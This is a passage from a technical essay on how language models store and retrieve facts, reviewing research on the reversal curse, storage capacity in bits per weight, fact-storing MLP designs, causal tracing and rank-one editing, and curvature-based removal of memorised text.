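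*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get models to answer some reverse questions without showing them any reversed facts. The method adds statements to the training data such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information. A model with 1 billion weights then answered up to 50 per cent of reverse questions, compared with almost none before.

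They also prove that the method works in a simplified one-layer transformer. A case with one married couple gives the idea. Let the entries of a small matrix be the strengths of four links:

| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | *a* | 1 |
| From Bob | *x* | *b* |

Learning "Alice's husband is Bob" sets one entry to 1. In this kind of model, training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours rows that resemble each other. If the husband fact is the only constraint, the smallest norm comes from setting *a*, *b* and *x* to 0, so nothing leads from Bob back to Alice. The added statements set *a* and *b* to 1. For *x* up to 1 the norm is then

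√(4 + (1 − *x*)²)

which is smallest at *x* = 1, when both rows are (1, 1). Training has filled in the link from Bob to Alice because that makes the matrix simpler. (The actual proof concerns the relative scores of many couples.)

In this example, the two directions still have separate entries in the matrix. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of the same separation in trained models that can answer reverse questions. They compared two training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. One uses a model that reads text in both directions, and the other uses an ordinary model and places a copy of the text with hidden words before the full text. Most facts appeared in both orders during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one.

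| Test | Two-directional model | Ordinary model | Either, if the first entity is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column explains much of the success. When the method hides "Daphne Barrington" and leaves the film title, the model has to predict her name from the film, which is the reverse association. If the researchers never hid the first entity, the model never learned to go back. (The two models differ in size and design, so the first two columns don't show which method is better.)

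Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity of the MLP neurons for a fact and its reverse, and the two patterns remained far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't tell the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and certain other facts. It should have been able to if the model had a standard operation for reversing facts. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, although a linear test could miss a more complicated connection.

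*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a deeper cause, arguing that transformers are poor at binding what they learn about one thing into a single concept because they work from names as they appear in the text. On this view, a model may represent Daphne Barrington differently when her name starts a sentence than when it is the answer.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

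Some facts are stored in the right direction and still don't reach the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

knowledge = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher

The measure is the share of wrong answers that score lower than the right one, so a right answer that outscores three of four wrong ones gives a result of 0.75. Each answer's score can come from the model's output, such as the probability the model gives that answer, or from a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If the classifier ranks answers better than any score from the output, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

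They tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The classifier ranked answers better in all three, by 40 per cent on average in relative terms. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the classifier put the right answer ahead of every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. (For these questions, the researchers added the right answer to the list themselves.)

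Some of those cases could be luck, particularly where the model kept repeating a few wrong answers, so the right one competed with few alternatives. The classifier also has an advantage because it sees the proposed answer together with the question, which may let the model use associations that the question alone wouldn't reach. This task is easier than recall, but it would be hard to do well if the weights contained nothing about the fact.

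A weak association can also be enough for a model to recognize the right answer but not to recall it. Suppose the right answer has a 90 per cent chance of outscoring any given wrong one, and these chances are independent. It will usually outscore a single wrong answer, but its chance of outscoring 50 at once is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Written reasoning can help a model recall some facts that it misses when answering directly, but the weaker the association, the less likely the right answer is to appear at all.

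Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed this difference through training. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, using only plain statements. Then they tested generation ("What is the cure?") and verification ("Is this the cure?", with right and wrong candidates). Verification always developed before generation. At some points during training, a model could judge candidates with accuracy well above chance while producing almost no right answers.

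When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, but verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. So a model may retain a fact it can no longer state. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real data. For thinly covered events, such as old basketball games, they could often verify a result they couldn't state.

After training on a new answer to replace an old one, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted both as correct. We would expect this if training adds an association without deleting the earlier one. A model that checked its stored facts for consistency should reject one of the two answers, at least for attributes that have only one value, such as a birthplace. The result is less informative for cures, because a disease can have more than one.

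### Correct answers that are not recall

A model can also appear to recall a fact when it is guessing. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored the writer's birthplace, or it may only associate her name with Swedish people. Saynova and colleagues use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024, revised 2025) to argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a model recalled a fact. Such rules of thumb often accompany memorisation. This one would give the wrong birthplace for the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who was born in Detroit.

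A correct answer to the original prompt doesn't show whether the model recalled facts about Lindgren or guessed from the sound of the name. One way to test for a guess is to replace Lindgren with an invented name that sounds equally Swedish. A model that relies on the sound should still answer "Sweden", while one that relies on stored facts about Lindgren no longer has the name it needs to retrieve them.

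Saynova and colleagues developed a procedure for sorting prompts into four groups: exact recall of a fact, answers based on a heuristic such as the sound of a name, pure guesses, and language modelling that doesn't involve a fact. They sort the prompts separately for each model, because one model may have stored a birthplace that another has to guess. For each group, they use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find which activations can restore an answer after they disrupt the input. They also use information flow analysis to find which positions the answer draws on.

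The tests confirmed earlier findings that MLP layers in the middle of the model are important for exact recall. For heuristics and guesses, the critical components were late MLP layers at the last position. As with "Pickleball", these layers can favour a likely answer, which is sometimes correct, even if no information specific to the person arrives from the name.

Experiments on recall can therefore give a misleading average if some of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. The Gemma study reduces this risk by requiring two correct attributes, and the study of Pythia's athletes does so with a 50 per cent probability threshold. Neither removes it, because a model can assign a high probability to a guess, and a Swedish-sounding name may suggest both a birthplace and a native language.

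## How many facts fit in the weights, and where they are

Researchers who measure how much a model can store usually train it on random, invented facts. The model can't guess these facts from the sound of a name, and the researchers know exactly how many bits the data contains. After training, they calculate how many of those bits the model has retained and divide by the number of weights. The result is the model's capacity in bits per weight, which most papers call "bits per parameter".

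### Two bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made one of the best-known measurements in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so the facts about one person come to

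log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

A program turned these facts into short biographies, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. GPT-2-style models were then trained only on these biographies.

The score counts only the words that state a fact. A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" earns nothing. Leaving out the names, the score for one person is

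bits stored = 47.6 − log₂(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right values. A model that is certain of all the right values scores 47.6. If it is certain of the pronoun but gives the right value only a probability of one half for each of the other five attributes, *p* is 1/32 and it loses 5 bits. A model that has learned the lists of possible values but nothing about this person scores 0. The full measure adds between 3 and 14 bits per person for names, depending on how many of the 160 million possible names are in use.

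When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million weights and for most combinations of depth and width. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. The models were trained with 16-bit numbers, but rounding the finished weights to 8 bits made almost no difference. Rounding them to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

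### Why random tokens give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits. If a trained model assigns a sequence a high enough probability that it can be encoded in 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604 bits.

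The total number of bits a model memorizes rises as the dataset grows, then levels off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is about 36,000 sequences' worth, or 3.65 bits per weight. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the average was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent.

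Morris and colleagues note that their figure is higher than 2 but don't explain why. At least two differences between the experiments could matter. The measurement for random sequences counts every token, whereas the one for biographies counts only facts and names, although the model also needs weights to produce the sentences around them. The random-token models also trained for much longer, on about 2 billion sequences in total. In a dataset of 40,000, each sequence therefore appeared roughly 51,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for a fact in the biographies. But longer training may not explain much, since Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that it would have raised their figure.

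Later measurements vary more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Both figures are amounts the models stored, so the true limits could be higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

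### A claim that capacity grows much faster

These estimates treat capacity as proportional to the number of weights. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that transformers can store far more. They trained one-layer models on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the narrowest model that got every one right. They tuned the training settings carefully and presented each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts, *N*, rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only with log *N*. A layer's weights grow with the square of its width, so the layer needed only about (log *N*)² weights.

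That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds the starting vector of every token. In these experiments each entity had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. At a width of 8, the model has only 888 weights outside the table. By the counting argument, those weights can't hold tens of thousands of random facts, so most of the information must be in the table. The experiments show that a small model can store facts in its embeddings when each entity has its own, but they don't show that a weight can hold more bits. A language model couldn't store people's biographies this way, because its vocabulary is fixed and millions of names share the same tokens.

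At a fixed width and training budget, the number of facts a model stored grew more slowly than the number of layers, roughly as the number of layers raised to the power 0.65. A logarithmic curve fitted the data equally well.

### Facts in a model with 8 billion weights

The table below converts these estimates into numbers of facts, assuming 10 bits per fact, as in the earlier calculation for attributes with a thousand equally likely values.

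| Capacity per weight | Total for 8 billion weights | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (100 presentations) | 8 billion bits | 0.8 billion |
| 2 bits (1,000 presentations) | 16 billion bits | 1.6 billion |
| 3.6 bits (random tokens) | 29 billion bits | 2.9 billion |

At 2 bits per weight, the million biographies of 300 bits each would take up 150 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Lu and colleagues (2024) were far less optimistic, estimating that the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would need about 1,000 billion weights. But they trained for at most 200 passes over the data when measuring how capacity grows with model size, which Basareh and colleagues argue was too few.

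A real model won't reach these totals, because it also uses its weights for grammar, programming languages and everything else in its training text. Useless text can greatly reduce a model's capacity for facts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the capacity for useful facts, each presented 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. That would reduce the 0.8 billion facts in the table to 40 million. With a special token at the start of every useful passage, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. The models had learned from the data alone to prioritize text with this token.

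### How facts can outnumber neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 1.6 billion facts would come to roughly 3,500 per neuron. Each neuron has 12,288 weights of its own, which at 2 bits each could hold about 2,500 facts of 10 bits, so storing thousands of facts per neuron is plausible. It is harder to explain how the model can retrieve one of these facts without the others.

In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues describe a small circuit whose neurons compute two matches and multiply them, as SwiGLU neurons do. Suppose there is one neuron for each name token, and the key for Michael Jordan has +1 in the "Michael" direction and −1 in the "Jordan" direction. Each neuron's first match checks only for its own token and passes through a ReLU. Michael's neuron gets 1, while Jordan's gets −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so only Michael's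 neuron can have a nonzero output.

The second match contains the stored facts. Let 3 stand for basketball and 7 for swimming. The second set of weights in Michael's neuron has −3 for "Jordan", −7 for "Phelps" and 0 for "Michael". The output for Michael Jordan is

1 × (1 × 0 + (−1) × (−3)) = 3

and for Michael Phelps it is 7. One neuron can thus store a separate number for every surname that goes with Michael. With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 neurons can store 999,000 numbers.

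Real keys are less tidy. For more general keys, the designers pick the weights for the first match at random, then solve linear equations for the second, which takes about two weights per stored number. Storing a whole value vector this way would require a copy of the circuit for each entry, so they use the short code described earlier instead. The number of weights then grows only as the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible values.

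Nichani and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if its number of weights grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. Basareh and colleagues note that either the attention weights or the MLP weights can store the facts. According to Dugan and colleagues, however, the MLP constructed in the proof needed over 100 times as many weights as a trained one when the keys and values were spread evenly in all directions, and it failed on the unevenly spread vectors of real models.

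*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that multiplies two random projections of the key. This roughly squares the overlap between keys, so the overlap between Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps falls from ½ to ¼. The combined score for swimming from the three Olympic swimmers called Michael falls from 1½ in the linear memory to ¾. This is less than basketball's 1, so the memory returns the right sport.

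For evenly spread keys and values, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

1 − *c* √(*F* log *F* / (*m d*))

where *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of neurons, *d* the width of the residual stream and *c* a constant. The product *m d* is the number of weights in one of the layer's matrices. The limit on *F* therefore depends on the number of weights and not just on the number of neurons, as it would if each neuron held one fact. For the same number of facts, the construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best version of this one.

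A layer also needs to tolerate some error in its keys, because attention heads don't produce perfectly clean ones. When Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP layer into a transformer, the whole model still made mistakes even though the layer returned the right answer for every clean key. The mistakes stopped only when the right answers outscored the wrong ones by a clear margin. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trade-off, in which designs that store more facts are harder for a transformer to use.

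### What training finds

A network can also memorise more items than it has dimensions. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, the network gave each one its own direction, evenly spaced around a circle. This works because the network processes only one example at a time. But a hundred examples would be only 3.6 degrees apart, so the weights would have to be very precise. With thousands of examples, the network instead represented five general features, arranged in a pentagon.

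No one has yet reproduced by hand what training does, even in very simple cases. An open challenge from 2026 is to write, without training, the weights of a one-layer network that maps random pairs of tokens to random labels. In the first attempt, each label has a set of neurons that stay inactive for every fact with that label. When active, these neurons lower the label's score, so the right label scores higher than the wrong ones.

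If 90 per cent of the answers have to be right, the number of facts the hand-written networks hold grows as the 1.93rd power of their width, almost as fast as the 1.97th power for trained networks. But the trained networks hold about 9.7 times as many facts. Training only the output weights of the hand-written networks narrows the gap to about 3.5 times. If every answer has to be right, the fully hand-written networks fall further behind as the networks get larger. The trained networks also seem to identify labels by which neurons are active, which is the opposite of the hand-written scheme.

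Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP layer of this kind is exactly equivalent to an associative memory with a suitable measure of similarity between keys, provided the stored examples are varied enough. Like the key-value formula, this equivalence holds even for a layer with random weights, so we can't infer from it which of the possible schemes a trained layer uses.

### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

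A fact could be stored in a single layer even if it shares its weights with thousands of others. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for such a layer with causal tracing, which disrupts the name in the prompt until the model gets the answer wrong, then restores activations from an undisturbed run. If restoring the activation at one layer and position brings the answer back, that activation carries information the model uses to produce the answer. The results pointed to early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the name.

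If the fact is there, one should be able to change it there. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain with the example of making a model associate the saxophonist John Coltrane with the piano. ROME treats the down-projection of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The layer's activity at "Coltrane" is the key **k**, and an optimisation procedure finds a value that makes the model answer "piano". In the notation of the earlier section, the edited matrix is

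**M**′ = **M** + (**C**⁻¹**k**) ⊗ **u**

where **u** is a vector chosen so that **k** now returns the new value. **C** is the sum of **k**ᵢ ⊗ **k**ᵢ over the keys already in use. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds a single outer product.

Adding **k** ⊗ **u** would be simpler but would change other answers too. Let Michael Jordan's key be (1, 0) and Michael Phelps's be (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap by 0.6. Adding a change with Jordan's key would then pass 60 per cent of it on to Phelps. Multiplying Jordan's key by **C**⁻¹ gives (1, −0.75). Its dot products with the two keys are

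- Jordan: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1
- Phelps: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

The whole change applies to Jordan and none to Phelps. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so no direction is orthogonal to all the other keys, and the formula can only minimize the total disturbance.

### Editing works in the wrong places

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues (2023) then compared tracing with editing directly and found, according to Kowshik and Feucht, that tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit. Editing a layer other than the one tracing picks out can also change a fact.

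This makes more sense if an edit doesn't remove the old fact. Suppose that three layers add 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to the basketball score at "Jordan". Tracing would point to the first layer. If an edit makes the second layer add 2 to tennis instead of 0.3 to basketball, the model will answer tennis, which now scores 2 to basketball's 0.9, although most of the basketball association is still in the other two layers. Similarly, the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained still accepted old answers that they no longer produced.

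Designers can confine a model's facts to one layer by preventing the rest of the model from storing them. Dugan and colleagues adapted one-layer transformers to use a separate fact-storing MLP. When they replaced that MLP with one holding different facts, the model immediately gave the new answers, and its loss on unrelated tokens changed by less than 3 per cent. On the task of changing 10 per cent of the facts, swapping the MLP scored twice as high as ROME and similar methods.

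Ordinary training can store facts outside the MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from their models and, with 1,000 presentations of each fact, still measured about 2 bits per weight, so the attention weights must have stored the facts. With 100 presentations, removing the MLP layers cut the capacity per weight by a factor of more than 1.5. Facts may therefore be stored in MLP layers mainly because training stores them there faster.

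### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tried to find out which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. All the prompts had one-token answers that the model got right. The search works as follows for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is":

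1. Copy the name's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, so that nothing further happens to them. The earliest layer for which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the path. In the paper's example this is layer 9.
2. Run a second prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Then feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a higher layer, and give the layers in between the activations from the Gates prompt. Jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump skips too much. Layer 4 is the highest layer that still gives "German", so it becomes the first step.
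3. Start again from the output of layer 4 and look for the longest jump that works. This one reaches layer 8. Repeat until the name needs no more processing.

To find an alternative path, the researchers repeated the search without requiring it to stop at the layer found in the first step. The table shows the averages for both searches. Layer numbers start at 0, and path lengths count the starting vectors as one step.

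| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

In most cases, no single layer was enough. The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, whose main path skipped only 0.7 layers on average. Two thirds of LLaMA's paths used every layer up to the last one they needed.

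The alternative paths were longer, ended much deeper in the model and skipped many more layers. For 35 per cent of the prompts in LLaMA and 33 per cent in Qwen, at least one hybrid path, which joined the start of a main path to the end of its alternative, also worked. Several layers in one path sometimes performed the same function as a single layer in the other.

### The end of the path is not always enough

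Hochman and colleagues found that the model needs the name's vector at the end of the path, but that this vector is often not enough for recall. When they replaced the vector there and in all higher layers with the one from the other prompt, the model failed in over 99 per cent of cases. When they kept it but gave all the earlier layers the other prompt's activations, LLaMA still failed in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56 per cent. The second result suggests that recall involves more than filling the name's vector with attributes for later heads to read.

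The likely reason is that attention heads at later positions also read the name while the model is still processing it. In half of LLaMA's main paths and 64 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the name directly to a later position. About 15 per cent of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, when the model can hardly have looked up the attribute yet, so some of the lookup may happen at other positions.

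The model also didn't usually need a vector from which it could write out the person's name. When the researchers inserted vectors from each path into another prompt designed to make the model write the full name, it did so for only 13 per cent of the main paths in LLaMA and 9 per cent in Qwen. The vectors might still identify the person in a form this test can't decode, but the result doesn't fit well with a strict sequence in which the model fully identifies the person before looking up their attributes.

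### How much redundancy this proves

The alternative paths are artificial, because the search bypasses the layers the model would normally use and then finds others that can replace them. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use the deeper layers this way in an ordinary run or whether the paths are remnants of training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of an earlier Merkel vector instead of the Gates activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, while the main paths hardly changed.

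However, the search may have missed many paths, because it looks for only two per prompt and always takes the longest jump that works, without trying other combinations of layers.

The conclusion that facts are distributed over several layers is harder to justify than the finding that several layers have to process the name. Hochman and colleagues themselves list three things a necessary layer might do: extract part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the name for that extraction, or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. Only the first requires the layer to store any of the fact. The athlete study found that combining two or more tokens into one name takes several early layers, so only one or two steps in a path of five or six could be adding the answer.

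They also suggest an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues. If the name's vector has to go through several transformations, an edit to any of them can succeed, whether or not the fact is stored there. This could be true even if most of the fact were in a single layer.

### What happens to Jordan's row

A real model's facts are less neatly separated than those in the simple table of three athletes, where Jordan's facts formed one row of one matrix. Each weight helps to store many facts, as it must if there are more facts than neurons. Several layers may each supply part of an answer, and other layers may be able to supply it if those layers are bypassed.

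The basic operation stays the same with both changes. The residual stream adds the outputs of all the layers, so contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to basketball have the same effect as a single row with 1.2. A key that activates 200 neurons can retrieve a sum of 200 partial values. In both cases the name is the cue, and the association with basketball comes from the weights. Entity cells are compatible with this, because a single neuron in layer 2 might identify Barack Obama while later layers supply his wife's name.

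The row picture is more misleading about removing facts. The weights that store Jordan's sport also store facts about other people, so changing them may affect those facts too. A change that stops one path from producing "basketball" may also leave another that still can. If each fact had its own row, deleting "basketball" from Jordan's would remove that fact and leave everything else intact.

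## Whether combination and recall are two operations or two descriptions

Beckmann raises an objection to his own distinction between feature combination and feature recall. One can read every matrix product by rows or by columns, so the two may be descriptions of the same operation.

### Beckmann's two answers

One answer is to accept the objection and treat the distinction as a matter of interpretation. On this view, the circle detector makes more sense as combination and the lookup of Jordan's sport makes more sense as recall, but there is no further fact about which operation a layer performs, so a description of it as one or the other can be unhelpful but not wrong. The drawback is that the boundary between the two is blurred. Beckmann concedes that one could redescribe recalling many features from one input as combining that input with many stored associations.

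His more ambitious answer is to find a measurable property of trained weights that determines which reading is right. The distinction would then be a claim about networks that could turn out to be false. Researchers might find no such property, or find one that doesn't match the cases people recognise as recall.

The objection proves less than it may seem to, because even a plain lookup table can be described as combination. A computer can fetch row 23 of a table without multiplying anything, but we can also write that step as a matrix product, with an input that has a 1 in position 23 and zeros everywhere else, and read the product by columns as a weighted sum. So being able to describe a layer as combination is no evidence that it isn't a lookup.

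### The connectivity ratio

Beckmann suggests a property that researchers could measure. In combination, many input features contribute to one output feature. In recall, a single input feature does most of the work. For an output feature *k*, he defines the connectivity ratio as

CR_k = max |*w*_ik| / Σ |*w*_ik|

where *w*_ik is the weight from input feature *i* to output feature *k*. The numerator is the largest of these weights in absolute value and the denominator is the sum of them all. A ratio near 1 would indicate recall, and a ratio near 0 would indicate combination.

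He doesn't calculate the ratio for any example. The following table, which is not his, applies it to the toy cases used so far.

| Output feature | Weights into it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, in the table of three athletes | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Basketball, in the same table | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Michael Jordan, from the two parts of his name | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Circle | eight equal weights | 0.125 |
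| Basketball, with a thousand players | a thousand equal weights | 0.001 |

(Beckmann doesn't give the circle detector's eight weights. If they are the 3s and 1s assumed earlier, the ratio is 3/16, or about 0.19.)

The last row is a clear case of recall, but it has the lowest ratio in the table, so it counts as combination. The ratio depends on how many entities share an attribute. An attribute of one person scores 1 and an attribute of a thousand people scores 0.001, even if the model stores every link in the same way. The two rows with a ratio of 0.5 are also a problem, because one involves recalling a sport and the other involves recognizing a name, which Beckmann himself treats as combination.

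The ratio can also be wrong in the other direction. A layer that passes every feature on unchanged has a single nonzero weight into each output. All its ratios are therefore 1, the score for perfect recall, even though the layer retrieves nothing.

### Scaling by what is active

The thousand players cause trouble because the ratio counts every input that could ever lead to "basketball". In any one text only a few of them are active. In a footnote, Beckmann mentions a variant that scales each weight by the activation of its input on the present run:

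CR_k(**x**) = max |*x*_i *w*_ik| / Σ |*x*_i *w*_ik|

This repairs the counterexample, and recall now scores much higher than combination. If the text mentions Michael Jordan and no other player is active, the sum has only one nonzero term, so the ratio for basketball is 1 no matter how many players the matrix stores. For a complete circle, the eight inputs are four 3s and four 1s, so with equal weights the ratio is 3/16.

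But the repair works only when the inputs are very clean. Suppose the other 999 players are each active at a strength of 0.01. Together they add 9.99 to the denominator, and Jordan's ratio falls from 1 to 0.09, which is lower than the circle's. Incomplete patterns cause the opposite error. A picture with only the top-left stroke of the circle gives inputs of 3, 1 and six zeros, so the circle feature has a ratio of 0.75 and looks like recall. Counting only outputs above some threshold could exclude this case, since the single stroke produces a total of 4 and the full circle produces 16.

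The variant also changes the distinction so that it applies to what a layer does on a particular run. The same weights could therefore perform recall for one text and combination for another. This seems closer to the original idea of a trigger, but it no longer sorts a network's weights into two fixed kinds.

Beckmann adds that researchers would have to compute the ratio between features, because neurons usually respond to several things. They would first need a tool such as a transcoder to separate the features, and the ratio would depend on how the tool divides them. The ratio for basketball would be 0.001 if the tool finds a feature for each of a thousand players, but 1 if it finds a single "basketball player" feature that is already active in the input. This is a serious difficulty given how poorly the transcoder's features matched the MLP layer's own values in the comparison by Ye and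 colleagues.

He proposes two tests. Researchers could check whether high ratios in a trained model belong to recognisable associations, and they could plot the ratios of many features to see whether they form two separate groups. He also expects more recall in early MLP layers and more combination in later ones, because another study describes early layers as producing many candidate next tokens and later layers as narrowing them down. His February 2026 paper reports no results for any of this, and nobody seems to have published the measurement since. Two separate groups wouldn't settle the matter, because with the original ratio they could be attributes that many entities share and attributes that few do.

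### Weights that serve many texts or few

Weights can also be compared by how many inputs they are useful for, without choosing between the two readings. Weights that store one man's birthplace should matter to very few texts, while weights that help with grammar should matter to nearly all. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used a difference of this kind to remove memorised material from a model.

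Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. If the loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly in some direction, that direction has high curvature. Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, since a model can recite a text exactly only if certain weights stay very close to their trained values. But Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when one averages curvature over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 20 for one memorised text and 0 for 99 others has an average of 0.2, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 100 texts has an average of 1. Directions that serve a single text therefore tend to have lower average curvature than directions that many texts share.

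The researchers estimated these averages in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They ran about 20 million tokens through it and recorded what went into each MLP matrix and how the loss depended on what came out. They then wrote each matrix as a sum of simple components,

**W** = Σ *C*_ij **u**_i ⊗ **v**_j

where each **v** is a direction in the matrix's input, each **u** is a direction in its output, and *C*_ij is the amount of that pair in the matrix. The estimated curvature of a component is λ_i μ_j, where μ_j measures how strongly inputs vary along **v**_j and λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds along **u**_i. The team kept the components with the highest products until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

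| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the most relevant to recall. The model could still find an answer in a text it was given, but it had more trouble when the answer had to come from its weights. If it had become worse at understanding questions in general, both scores would have fallen.

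An experiment with an image classifier separates memory from general features even more clearly, because the researchers knew exactly which labels the network had to memorise. They replaced 10 per cent of the training labels with random ones before training it. For the mislabelled images, the edit reduced how often the network gave the random label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and increased how often it gave the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network could evidently already recognise many of the mislabelled images from general features, but the memorised labels had overridden the result.

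Editing the language model impaired its arithmetic more than its recall of facts, so the edit did not cleanly separate memory from computation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that work like entries in an addition table. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the removed components could also perform precise calculations that few texts need.

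The edit hardly changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced accuracy on companies' chief executives by 78 per cent relative to the original model. (The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate and comes from a related model with different training data.) Apparently, if a fact appears in enough texts, the model can recall it using weights that survive the edit. The method therefore seems to separate widely used weights from narrowly used ones. That distinction overlaps with the one between combination and recall but isn't the same.

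A model that answers wrongly after the edit may still contain the fact. The team edited the two matrices that compute the matches for each neuron but left the down-projections, which contain the values, unchanged. Some facts may therefore remain there without a key that retrieves them. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed memories, and they expect that further training could bring memorised material back.

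### Looking for separate components

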